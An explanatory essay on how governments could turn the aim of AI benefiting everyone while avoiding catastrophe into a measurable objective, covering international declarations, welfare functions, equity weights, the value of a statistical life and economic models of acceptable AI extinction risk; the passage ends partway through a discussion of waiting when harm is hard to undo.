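# Maximising global well-being from AI while minimising the worst outcomes across cities and countries

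## What would a shared objective for AI involve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for computer systems that learn from data and produce text, predictions, decisions or actions. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Most governments therefore make policy for a technology that others build, but they still have many decisions to make. Cities buy AI tools for their services and decide whether to permit data centres. Countries write safety rules and fund research, and international bodies try to get countries to act together.

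Officials at all of these levels describe much the same aim, which is that AI should benefit everyone and nobody should have to live through the worst things it could do. "Benefit" most naturally means a gain in well-being, or how well people's lives go. This includes income, health, security, relationships and people's own judgement of their lives. The worst outcomes range up to catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or comparable loss.

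Hardly anyone objects to this aim. The difficulty is defining it precisely enough for a jurisdiction (a place that can make its own rules, such as a city, a state, a country or the European Union) to choose between two policies, and for an auditor to tell ten years later whether the chosen policy worked.

### How officials word the aim

In 2024, United Nations member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, in which they undertook to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". To do this, they specifically committed to setting up a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue. They have kept both commitments. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's first report on 1 July 2026 and held the dialogue in Geneva a few days later. However, meeting these commitments does not show whether humanity is any better off.

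The same governments were more specific about internet access. They counted 2.6 billion people still offline and committed to connecting all schools and hospitals by 2030, a target that can be checked in 2031 by counting the schools still without a connection.

The scientific panel's wording is more ambitious. Its members wrote of "realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks". Taken literally, these goals conflict, because the surest way to minimise the risk from a powerful model is not to build it, which forfeits the benefits. Pursuing both requires deciding how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and the panel did not specify this. That decision is a job for governments, since the General Assembly gave the panel a scientific mandate and its members describe their work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". But when governments met in Geneva, the co-chairs'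 summary in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* recorded only that AI holds promise "provided its opportunities are weighed against its risks", without specifying how much weight to give each.

The British government started from the risks. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI out of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and proposed four guardrails for it:

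- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The word "always" makes this sentence stricter than anything in the UN compact. Taken literally, it forbids an AI system that has escaped human control, however much good the system does. But it doesn't specify how likely a loss of control must be before a government stops a project, or which humans must be in control. A company that kept perfect control of a system and used it against the public would satisfy the sentence, though presumably not the fourth guardrail. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international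 standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and those may fill some of these gaps.

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, has the wording closest to well-being. It opens with a Sanskrit motto, translated there as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the participants wrote that AI's promise is best realised when its benefits are "shared by humanity". Its initiatives are voluntary, and the word "risk" does not appear in the text.

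G20 ministers who met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026 wanted to "maximize the benefits for all our peoples", a goal limited to their own populations. They also asked members to preserve national sovereignty over the governance of new technologies, so each government would be maximising benefits for its own people under its own rules. Mayors have a still narrower focus on their own cities. When Bloomberg Philanthropies (2026) launched a forum on AI for the mayors of ten large cities, Sadiq Khan of London hoped it would help make AI a force for good "so that all our citizens can share in the benefits".

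### Principles and objectives

All of these are principles, which name things that decision-makers should respect. An objective also ranks the available options, and people can fail to achieve it.

A health ministry with an AI tool that reads scans could put it in every clinic now or spend a year testing it first. Both options fit the objective "for the benefit of humanity", so that objective doesn't tell the ministry which to choose. To choose, the ministry needs to estimate how many patients the tool would help during that year and how many it would harm through errors that testing would have caught, then decide how to weigh the help against the harm. This lets it rank the two options and later check its estimates against what happened.

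There is a decent case for stopping at principles, although they let a signatory do almost anything with AI and remain in good standing. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. They would be unlikely to all endorse a text that fixed how much a gain in one country counts against a loss in another. Officials who answer for a number also tend to work to that number, so a badly chosen target can do more damage than a vague one. These two considerations probably explain much of the drafting.

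### Five choices

To turn the aim into an objective, somebody has to decide whose gains count, how to add them up, how to treat unlikely disasters, what to measure, and who answers for the result.

Economists say a person has *standing* if a government counts their gains and losses when it makes a decision. The word "humanity" gives standing to everyone alive. The phrase "all our peoples", in a G20 text, leaves out the people of most countries, unless the ministers meant it loosely. An objective can also give standing to people not yet born. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, writing for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based international body, aim for the "common well-being and long-term safety of humanity", where "long-term" seems to include future generations. The British guardrails do not mention future generations.

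Once a government knows whose gains count, it needs a *welfare function*, a rule that turns everyone's gains and losses into one ranking of policies. Suppose policy A gives one town 10 units of gain and its neighbour none, while policy B gives each town 4. A rule that adds up the gains ranks A first (10 against 8), and a rule that counts only the worse-off town ranks B first (4 against 0). Both rules are "for everyone", but the signatories of the UN compact leaned away from plain addition, since they wanted the benefits of digital cooperation "fairly distributed" and did not want them to worsen existing inequalities. But many welfare functions fit that description, and they rank actual policies differently.

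Adding up outcomes is harder when they are uncertain. The standard tool is *expected value*, which multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and sums the results. A policy with a 90% chance of saving 100 lives and a 10% chance of causing 200 deaths has an expected value of 90 minus 20, or 70 lives saved. This works well for everyday decisions that governments repeat many times, because the good and bad outcomes average out.

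A shared objective becomes contentious when it has to account for *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it matters despite its low probability. For example, if an accident that would kill 10 million people has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Yet a country could run that risk for a decade with about a 99.9% chance of no accident, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence about whether the risk existed.

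To compare those deaths with economic gains, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*. This is the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. That is what you get if 100,000 people would each give up $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. (The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. Prices and real incomes have risen since, and the value rises with them.)

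The imaginary accident would therefore cost 1,000 times $14.2 million, or $14.2 billion a year. By this measure, an AI policy that brought in $15 billion a year would be worth the risk.

Many people will object to this, for different reasons. One is that the $14.2 million comes from trade-offs over small risks to individuals, while the sudden death of 10 million people would also wreck institutions and supply chains, which no individual's $142 was meant to cover. Someone reasoning by expected value can accept that point and raise the price. Others disagree more deeply. They think some harms should have no price, and would set a *risk limit*, a maximum probability of a stated harm that no expected benefit can justify exceeding. Burnham's "always" seems to be the start of such a limit. Both approaches have a practical problem, because the one-in-10,000 figure in the example is made up. Yoshua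 Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in the United Nations announcement of its report that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement doesn't provide a probability, and both approaches need one or a workable substitute.

The choice of what to measure can determine the rest of a shared objective. The G20 ministers came nearest to a measurable aim when they wrote about trials of AI in public services. They want to set metrics for each use and expand the uses that deliver most. A city could already do this. It might find that an AI tool halves the time to issue a building permit, which is worth knowing but doesn't show that anyone's life is better. Tail risk is harder to measure because a decade can pass without a catastrophe. Governments can't wait to count catastrophes, so they have to measure something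 that comes earlier, such as what a model can do or how often its safeguards fail.

A shared objective would also have to settle who is accountable if it is missed. The signatories of the UN compact agreed to hold a high-level review, based on a progress report, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They did not say what happens if progress is poor, and they undertook to implement the compact while respecting national policies and priorities. Accountability also requires power over the outcome. According to Bloomberg Philanthropies, the mayors' forum exists because companies, legislators and international bodies make the defining choices about AI largely without mayors. It would be odd to hold a mayor accountable for the conduct of a laboratory on another continent. Even at the global level, that power is limited. Bengio told UN News, in an interview published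 in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), that the world lacks "good ways to steer the benefits" of AI to everybody.

### Why a town, a country and the world can rank the same policy differently

The choice of whose gains count can by itself set levels of government against each other. For example, developers wanted to build a 90-megawatt data centre in Iver, a Buckinghamshire village west of London. The site was a former landfill in the Green Belt, a ring of land that English planning rules keep mostly free of building. A data centre that size can run cloud services or AI models for users anywhere in the world, but the electricity and water demands and the loss of open land are local.

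Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* reports that Buckinghamshire Council twice refused permission for a data centre in Iver. The council objected to the location and environmental impacts, according to *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025) by Leigh Day, the law firm behind the later court challenge. A national minister then overruled the council on appeal in a decision letter issued on 9 July 2025 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025). Two campaign groups went to court, and in January 2026 the government accepted that it had wrongly granted permission, as Parke's *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre* (2026) reported. The concession concerned environmental effects that ministers had not fully considered, so it leaves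 open whether the gains elsewhere outweighed the harms in Iver.

Suppose a company can build a data centre in a town, build the same one abroad where power is cheaper, or not build it. The figures, invented to make the structure clearer, are net gains in millions of pounds.

| Who gains or loses | Build in the town | Build abroad | Don't build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town | −10 | +1 | 0 |
| The rest of the country | +30 | +15 | 0 |
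| The rest of the world | +60 | +90 | 0 |
| **Country in total** | +20 | +16 | 0 |
| **World in total** | +80 | +106 | 0 |

The town ranks the foreign site first, no site second and its own site last. The national government, which counts the town and the rest of the country, ranks the town's site first. A body that counted everyone would rank the foreign site first and the town's site second. All three agree on every figure in the table and use plain addition, so their rankings differ only because they count different people.

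A payment can resolve part of the disagreement. If the rest of the country paid the town £12 million to host the building, the town would come out £2 million ahead and would prefer its own site. The rest of the country would still do better than with the foreign site (£18 million against £15 million), so the two would agree. But the payment only moves money between them, so the world total would stay at £80 million, compared with £106 million for the foreign site.

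## Whose well-being counts, and how are gains in rich and poor places compared?

The data-centre example added up effects on the town, the country and the world in pounds, which counts a pound as equally valuable whoever receives it. An extra £1,000 a year buys a London surgeon a better holiday, but it could double the income of a farm labourer in one of the poorest countries. A government that wants AI to benefit everyone has to decide whether to count those as equal gains.

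### Four ways to add up gains

In the welfare functions below, c is what a person consumes in a year, u is how well that person's life goes (economists call this *utility*), and Σ is a sum over everyone whose well-being counts. Each function gives a policy a score, W.

The simplest one adds up money:

W = Σ c

Most cost-benefit analysis measures gains in money and adds them up. Analysts value a gain at what the person receiving it would pay for it, which they can estimate from what people buy and which jobs they take. They have no such evidence for utility. The best argument for adding up money is that a bigger total leaves more to share. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, they can compensate the losers and still be better off, and governments already have taxes and benefits for redistributing money.

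Another rule adds up utility, so that a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone who has few of them:

W = Σ u(c), where u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η), or ln c if η = 1

η (eta) is an *elasticity*. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value to them of one more dollar falls by about η%. If η is 0, the rule is the same as adding up money. If η is 1, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone who consumes a twentieth as much, and that factor of 20 is an equity weight.

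The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that distributional weights put everyone's welfare "on a level playing field" because they count a gain by how much it improves a life. The economist John Harsanyi made a more general argument in the 1950s that people who had to choose a policy, with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, would want the highest average utility, which for a fixed population is also the highest total.

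A third rule gives extra priority to the worse off, even after allowing for what a dollar is worth to them:

W = Σ g(u), where g rises more and more slowly as u goes up

Suppose a hospital has one course of a new drug and two patients whose lives it would improve by the same amount. One has been ill since childhood and the other has had a good life until now. Adding up utility gives a tie, but many people think the patient ill since childhood has the stronger claim. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view.

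*Maximin* takes priority as far as it will go and scores a policy by the person who does worst under it:

W = the lowest u of anyone

Its best-known defence comes from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know what position they would hold in society would guard against the worst one. The worst-off person under a maximin policy can also get a good answer to the question "why me?", because any alternative would leave somebody at least as badly off. (Rawls applied the idea to a society's basic institutions, and to goods such as income and opportunity instead of utility.)

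### Two countries and two policies

Suppose a rich country has 100 million people who consume $60,000 each, and a poor country has 400 million who consume $3,000 each. AI policy A raises consumption by 10% in the rich country and 2% in the poor one. Policy B raises it by 6% in the rich country and 3% in the poor one. These invented figures cover only gains and leave out any risk of catastrophe.

| Yearly gain | Policy A | Policy B |
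|---|---|---|
| Dollars, rich country | 100m × $6,000 = $600bn | 100m × $3,600 = $360bn |
| Dollars, poor country | 400m × $60 = $24bn | 400m × $90 = $36bn |
| **Dollars, total** | **$624bn** | **$396bn** |
| Utility as ln c, rich country | 100m × ln 1.10 = 9.53m | 100m × ln 1.06 = 5.83m |
| Utility as ln c, poor country | 400m × ln 1.02 = 7.92m | 400m × ln 1.03 = 11.82m |
| **Utility as ln c, total** | **17.45m** | **17.65m** |
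| Utility as −1/c, rich country | 152 | 94 |
| Utility as −1/c, poor country | 2,614 | 3,883 |
| **Utility as −1/c, total** | **2,766** | **3,978** |

In dollars, A wins easily, because 10% of $60,000 is a hundred times as much as 2% of $3,000.

With logarithms (η = 1), only percentage gains matter. A rich person's gain under A is ln 66,000 − ln 60,000 = ln 1.10, the same as for a 10% rise from any starting income. Policy A gives the 100 million people in the rich country four more percentage points than B does, worth 3.70 million units. Policy B gives the 400 million people in the poor country one more point than A does, worth 3.90 million. B's total gain is therefore about 1% higher, which is too close to rely on. If A raised consumption in the poor country by 2.1% instead of 2%, A's total would be higher.

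Utility of −1/c corresponds to η = 2, so a dollar is worth 400 times as much in the poor country as in the rich one. A rich person's gain under A is 1/60,000 − 1/66,000, or about 0.0000015, and 100 million such gains add up to 152. The units are arbitrary, but the totals can be compared, and B's is 44% higher.

The ranking flips at an η of about 0.98, and published government figures are higher. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging policy proposals, uses 1.3, taken from a review of international evidence. US guidance from 2023 recommended 1.4, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). B would win by about 20% at 1.3 and 26% at 1.4. However, both governments chose their figures for comparing people within one country, where incomes differ much less than they do here.

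Someone could also arrive at −1/c by believing that utility is ln c and applying the priority rule with g(u) = −e^(−u). So two officials could prefer B by the same 44%, one because they think money quickly loses its value to people as they get richer, and the other because they think the worse off have a stronger claim. Evidence about people's choices could change the first official's mind but has much less bearing on the second's view. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, by Acland and Greenberg, separates out "utility-weights", which only correct for the effect of income on what people will pay. An objective for AI should also keep these two reasons separate.

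Maximin also favours B, since the poorest people end up with $3,090 instead of $3,060. But it would rank B below a policy C that gave the poor country 3.01% and the rich country nothing. Choosing C over B would mean 100 million people forgoing $3,600 each so that 400 million could have another 30 cents each. Few people accept that, so most who care about the worst off prefer some version of the priority rule.

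The argument for adding up dollars still has some force here. Each person in the poor country gets $30 less under A than under B, or $12 billion less in all. If the rich country paid the poor one $13 billion out of its $600 billion gain, people in the poor country would gain $92.50 each and people in the rich country $5,870 each. Everyone would then be better off than under B, and A would win by all four rules. A tax office can collect such a payment within a country, but between countries it depends on the rich country's willingness to pay. Without it, people in the poor country get only their $60. An international body that ranks policies by total dollars should therefore write the payment into the policy.

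### Whether a government should count foreigners

All of these totals include everyone in both countries. If the rich country's government counted only its own people, it would choose A under every rule.

The government could also give foreigners' well-being less weight than citizens'. With logarithmic utility, it would choose B only if it gave a foreigner at least 95% of the weight it gave a citizen. With utility of −1/c, about 4.5% would be enough. A government that thinks money matters far more to the very poor can therefore be quite partial to its own citizens and still choose the same policy as an impartial one.

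The Green Book, which sets rules for British officials, defines the value of a proposal as its value to UK residents, leaving out visitors and potential residents. Officials can include some people overseas, such as service personnel, and for foreign aid they count costs and benefits in the country receiving it. A council has to consider significant effects on other parts of the country and show UK-wide figures next to any local ones. For the imaginary data centre, a council would show −10 for the town and +20 for the country, but leave out the +60 elsewhere.

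Departments must also follow the Green Book when they assess regulations. Suppose a British safety rule for AI models cost British companies £100 million, prevented £50 million of damage at home and prevented £500 million abroad. Its official net value would be minus £50 million, because the calculation excludes the damage prevented abroad. Ministers could still adopt the rule, but they would have to justify it on other grounds. Although the government signed up to AI governance "for the benefit of humanity" in the UN compact, its appraisal method counts effects on less than 1% of the world's population.

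US policy on standing, meaning whose well-being counts, has changed several times, most visibly over the *social cost of carbon*. *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich, 2024) quotes the Environmental Protection Agency's definition: the value of "the net harm to society" from emitting one metric ton of a greenhouse gas in a given year. A ton emitted in Texas does most of its damage outside the United States, so the value depends heavily on whether "society" includes people in other countries.

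During Donald Trump's first term, federal agencies counted only the damage that carbon dioxide emissions cause inside the United States and put it at about $7 a ton, using a 3% discount rate (the rate at which analysts shrink future costs). The Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide and used $51 at the same rate. Most of that sevenfold increase came from including damage in other countries. According to E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*, the EPA then proposed $190, which it kept in its final 2023 report. That second increase had other causes, including a lower discount rate.

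Some of the case for counting foreigners is moral, since a death from heat is as bad in Lahore as in Houston. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Joint SC GHG Comments on EPA Methane Rule* cites an argument from reciprocity that should also appeal to a government that cares only about its own citizens. For example, ten identical countries might each emit a ton of greenhouse gas that does $10 of damage in every country, and each could avoid emitting it for $40. If they count only damage at home, none will spend $40 to prevent $10 of damage, and each suffers $100 of damage from the ten tons. If they all count damage everywhere, each spends $40 and suffers no damage, so each is $60 better off. But one country can do better still by dropping out while the other nine carry on, because it then pays nothing and suffers only $10 of damage from its own ton. Reciprocity therefore justifies counting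 foreigners only as far as other countries can be expected to do the same.

The opposing argument is that a government spends its own citizens' money and answers to them at elections, so they are entitled to know what they get for it. That supports showing them a domestic figure, though it doesn't require hiding the global one. Fraas et al., in *Seven recommendations for pricing greenhouse gas emissions*, recommend using both.

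The American guidance took much the same approach. *Circular A-4* sets out how federal agencies should estimate the costs and benefits of regulations. In the version issued on 9 November 2023, the White House budget office told agencies that relevant effects could in some cases include those on noncitizens living abroad. An agency that made a global estimate was supposed to add one for US citizens and residents wherever it could separate the effects on them accurately. Agencies could also apply equity weights, and even use the weighted total as their main estimate, as long as they published the unweighted total too.

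This guidance began to cover proposed rules on 1 March 2024 and most other final rules on 1 January 2025. Thirty days later, Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which required the budget director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with a text from 1992. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately. An international objective that relied on American agencies to count foreigners' well-being would have lost that support within 15 months of the guidance's release, without any vote in Congress.

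Britain avoids this problem when it values carbon. Officials price a ton at what it costs to cut emissions enough to meet the country's legal targets, so they don't have to decide each time whose damage counts. Parliament dealt with that question when it set the targets. A government could handle AI risks similarly, by agreeing on a safety standard and then looking for the cheapest way to meet it.

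### What a life is worth at different incomes

Analysts who count foreigners' well-being must still decide how much weight to give their lives. People with less money will pay less for a little more safety, so the value of a statistical life is lower where incomes are lower.

The American value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, which is equivalent to paying $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Someone in the poor country, with a twentieth of the income, would pay $7.10 if they gave up the same share of it, which makes the value of a statistical life there $710,000. The figure is lower if people near subsistence can spare only a smaller share. With an income elasticity of 1.5 for willingness to pay, it is about $159,000.

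Suppose a health agency can deploy an AI diagnostic tool in only one of the two countries. It would save 100 lives a year in the rich country or 1,000 in the poor one. At these prices, the benefit is $1.42 billion in the rich country and $710 million in the poor one, so an agency that maximised total dollar benefits would choose the rich country, where the tool saves a tenth as many people. By the same arithmetic, a project that saved one life in the rich country and caused 19 deaths in the poor one would count as a net benefit.

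However, the lower figure makes sense when the people who get the safety also pay for it. Using the American figure, the poor country's government could justify requiring a safety feature that cost each person $50 and removed a one-in-100,000 risk, since $50 is less than $142. But people there value the reduction at $7.10 and would rather spend the $50 on food or school fees, so the requirement would make them worse off by their own judgement.

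Pricing lives this way becomes a problem when analysts add the values across rich and poor people. Equity weights can correct this. With η = 1, a dollar in the poor country counts 20 times as much as a dollar in the rich one, so a life there counts for 20 × $710,000, or $14.2 million, the same as a life in the rich country. The values match exactly only because, in this example, the amount people will pay falls in proportion to income. With η = 1.4, the weight is about 66, and a life in the poor country counts for $47 million, more than three times as much as one in the rich country.

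The other solution is to assign every life the same monetary value. British officials do this for domestic policy, using averages from representative samples of the population, and American agencies generally do too. That value then needs no equity weight. An analyst who added one anyway would multiply $14.2 million by 20 and value each life in the poor country at $284 million.

Common Dreams' opinion piece *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* quotes the reporter Rebecca Hersher, who said the EPA's new carbon figure was higher partly because the government had included climate-related deaths outside America for the first time. But the agency scaled the value of each death to income in the country where it would occur, so people in poor countries were now included but still counted for much less than Americans. A shared objective for AI described as counting everyone could also give poor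 people's lives less weight without anyone noticing, unless it included an explicit value for each life.

### Objections to a single total

Some critics think that no choice of weights or prices would help, because the mistake lies in adding people's gains together at all.

One version of this objection rests on rights. Suppose an AI system for checking benefit claims saves 30 million taxpayers $1 each but wrongly accuses 200 people of fraud, costing each of them $100,000. The savings total $30 million and the losses $20 million, so the system passes a test that only compares totals. But 200 people suffer serious harm so that each taxpayer can save a dollar. Rawls objected that adding up utility fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, because it treats one person's loss and another's gain as if they occurred within a single life. Equity weights and giving priority to the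 worse off reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the savings would still outweigh the harm if there were enough taxpayers.

Defenders of maximising total well-being reply that protecting rights also uses resources. Money for appeals and human reviewers could have gone to a hospital, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. Policymakers can combine the two views by letting rights rule out some policies and ranking the rest by total well-being. British officials already work within similar limits, since they must check whether a proposal would breach legal limits on pollution, whatever its benefits. The main difficulty is agreeing on a list of rights short enough to leave some policies to rank.

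Maximising global well-being can also conflict with national self-government. Rawls opposed applying his own principle to the whole world, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he gave an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely way of life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Maximising a global welfare function would mean continually moving money from the richer country to the poorer one, although both got what they chose. Similarly, a country might turn down an AI system that would raise its income because its citizens want teachers and judges to be human, and a world total would count that choice as a loss.

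This is a strong objection to letting an international body impose a ranking. It is weaker when the ranking only informs decisions, or when one country's choices harm another. For example, the people of a low-lying island did not choose the emissions that are flooding it. Rawls's example also assumes that both countries had a fair start, which is often untrue. Rawls also accepted a duty to help societies too burdened to run decent institutions.

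People also disagree about what makes a life go well. The worked example measured consumption, which leaves out much that people care about, such as friendship, faith and meaningful work. The Green Book allows a broader measure, a change of one point in someone's life satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 10) for one year. But a monk and an entrepreneur who both answer "8" may mean different things, and anyone who combines several measures into one index has to choose how to weight them.

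The economist Amartya Sen suggested handling such disagreement by ranking policies only where every reasonable set of weights gives the same order. Judged on consumption alone, policy A with the $13 billion payment beats policy B under all of those weights, so people could agree on it without agreeing on η. Without the payment, the order of A and B changes with the weights, and officials would have to tell ministers that the choice depends on values.

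Published guidance already points towards showing more than one total. The Green Book requires unweighted figures next to weighted ones, and warns that no single measure is enough to judge whether a proposal is worth the money. However, an official who publishes five totals can usually find one that went up. For an auditor to be able to check the result, the government has to name its main total before the policy starts, including whom it counts, which η it uses and what monetary value it assigns to a life.

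## How much benefit is worth how much risk of catastrophe?

The comparison of policies A and B counted gains in consumption but left out the risk of an AI catastrophe. An expected-value calculation can include both by giving each death a dollar value, known as the value of a statistical life. At the American figure of $14.2 million, an AI policy that gave everyone in the country a one-off gain of $14,200 would break even if it had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing them all.

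The economist Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to AI in two papers, one on how much to spend on making AI safer and the other on how much risk to accept in return for faster growth. In both, the catastrophe is human extinction.

### Jones's model of safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an American life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. But this is the most a country should pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it.

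To allow for that, Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. More spending lowers p(x), the probability that AI causes extinction at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. If people survive, the rest of this person's life is worth V in today's terms. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × V, where c + x = y

At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference. The dollar would have bought u′(c) of utility as consumption. As safety spending, it lowers the risk by −p′(x), and each unit of lower risk is worth V. This gives the first-order condition:

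u′(c) = −p′(x) × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns it into a product of three things:

x ÷ c = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is V converted into money and divided by annual consumption. It is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000.

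As a rough estimate, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, an effectiveness of 0.01. With a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones takes as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

The full model replaces these round numbers with a curve for how risk falls as spending rises. Its baseline assumptions are:

- Without any safety spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, ten years from now.
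- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the March 2025 version of the paper puts optimal spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. In 33.1% of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

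Jones used the same simulation figures in later presentations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported the conclusion as at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### The same figures in dollars

The recommended spending costs more than it is worth at Jones's own value of life. In slides from August 2025, Jones noted that spending a year's GDP cuts the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than a year's consumption of $56,000. Over the full ten years, giving up 15.8% of consumption costs about $88,000 per person, but the reduction in risk of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000.

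The discrepancy arises because Jones measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year of consumption, which makes benefits look ten times too large relative to costs. With both in the same units, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and in each of the paper's variations on it, except the one that counts a future generation. In the simulations, spending nothing would be best in roughly five runs out of six instead of one in three. The rough estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year over ten years, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

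The case for safety spending is still good, but it depends much more on the inputs than the published results suggest. In matched units, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so anyone who trusts that survey would still conclude that optimal spending is very large.

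The result also depends heavily on how effective safety spending is. If a country spent a year's GDP on safety, each additional dollar would reduce the risk by less, because the country would start with the cheapest measures. Those could be worth funding even if the risk is 1% or less.

It may also be impossible to reduce the risk without slowing AI down. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, went further, arguing that the only known method is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If so, the main downside of safety is the benefit that people go without, and Jones's other paper examines that trade-off.

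### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, a society decides whether to use an advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that the AI kills everyone at the start. Using the AI is worthwhile if the welfare it brings, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

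1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The result depends on η, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

| η | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume. At an η of 2, Americans are already fairly close to that ceiling, so even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would justify only a 7.1% risk of catastrophe. Near an η of 1, each doubling of income adds about as much utility as the last, and a society would accept a one-in-three risk of catastrophe to keep its income doubling.

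Official values of η fall in between. The same formula gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 15% with the Green Book's η of 1.3, and about 12% with the 1.4 in the withdrawn American guidance. Both η values came from work on ordinary differences in income, so they are poor evidence that British or American citizens would accept such a risk. An international body that took η from an appraisal manual could endorse that risk by accident.

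The last column of the table shows the case where AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises so much because extra consumption loses value as people get more of it, while a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from any discounting for delay. In a simple case with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles total welfare, so it would be worth up to a 50% chance of extinction. Deaths from cancer and deaths caused by AI count equally in the model, so a large enough cut in the first can justify a large risk of the second.

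This is a strong argument that caution about AI can lead to deaths. But the model assumes that society must use the AI now or never, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. In the example, AI would prevent the deaths of about 0.5% of the population each year. Counting only those lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Using the AI at a 29% risk could be better than never using it, but much worse than waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 5%.

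Rich and poor countries would also accept different risks. In a simpler version of the model, running an AI for another year raises consumption by 10% and has some chance of causing extinction. If that chance is 2%, the gamble is worth taking only for people who value a year of life at less than five times their yearly consumption (10% ÷ 2%). Jones puts the American figure at six, so Americans should refuse. With an η of 2, people who consume half as much value a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, so they should accept. Both groups are maximising expected value and agree on the odds, but extinction would also kill the people who refused.

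### Waiting when harm is hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model in which waiting is an option. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have a disastrous use, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt when

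extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × total cost of being stuck

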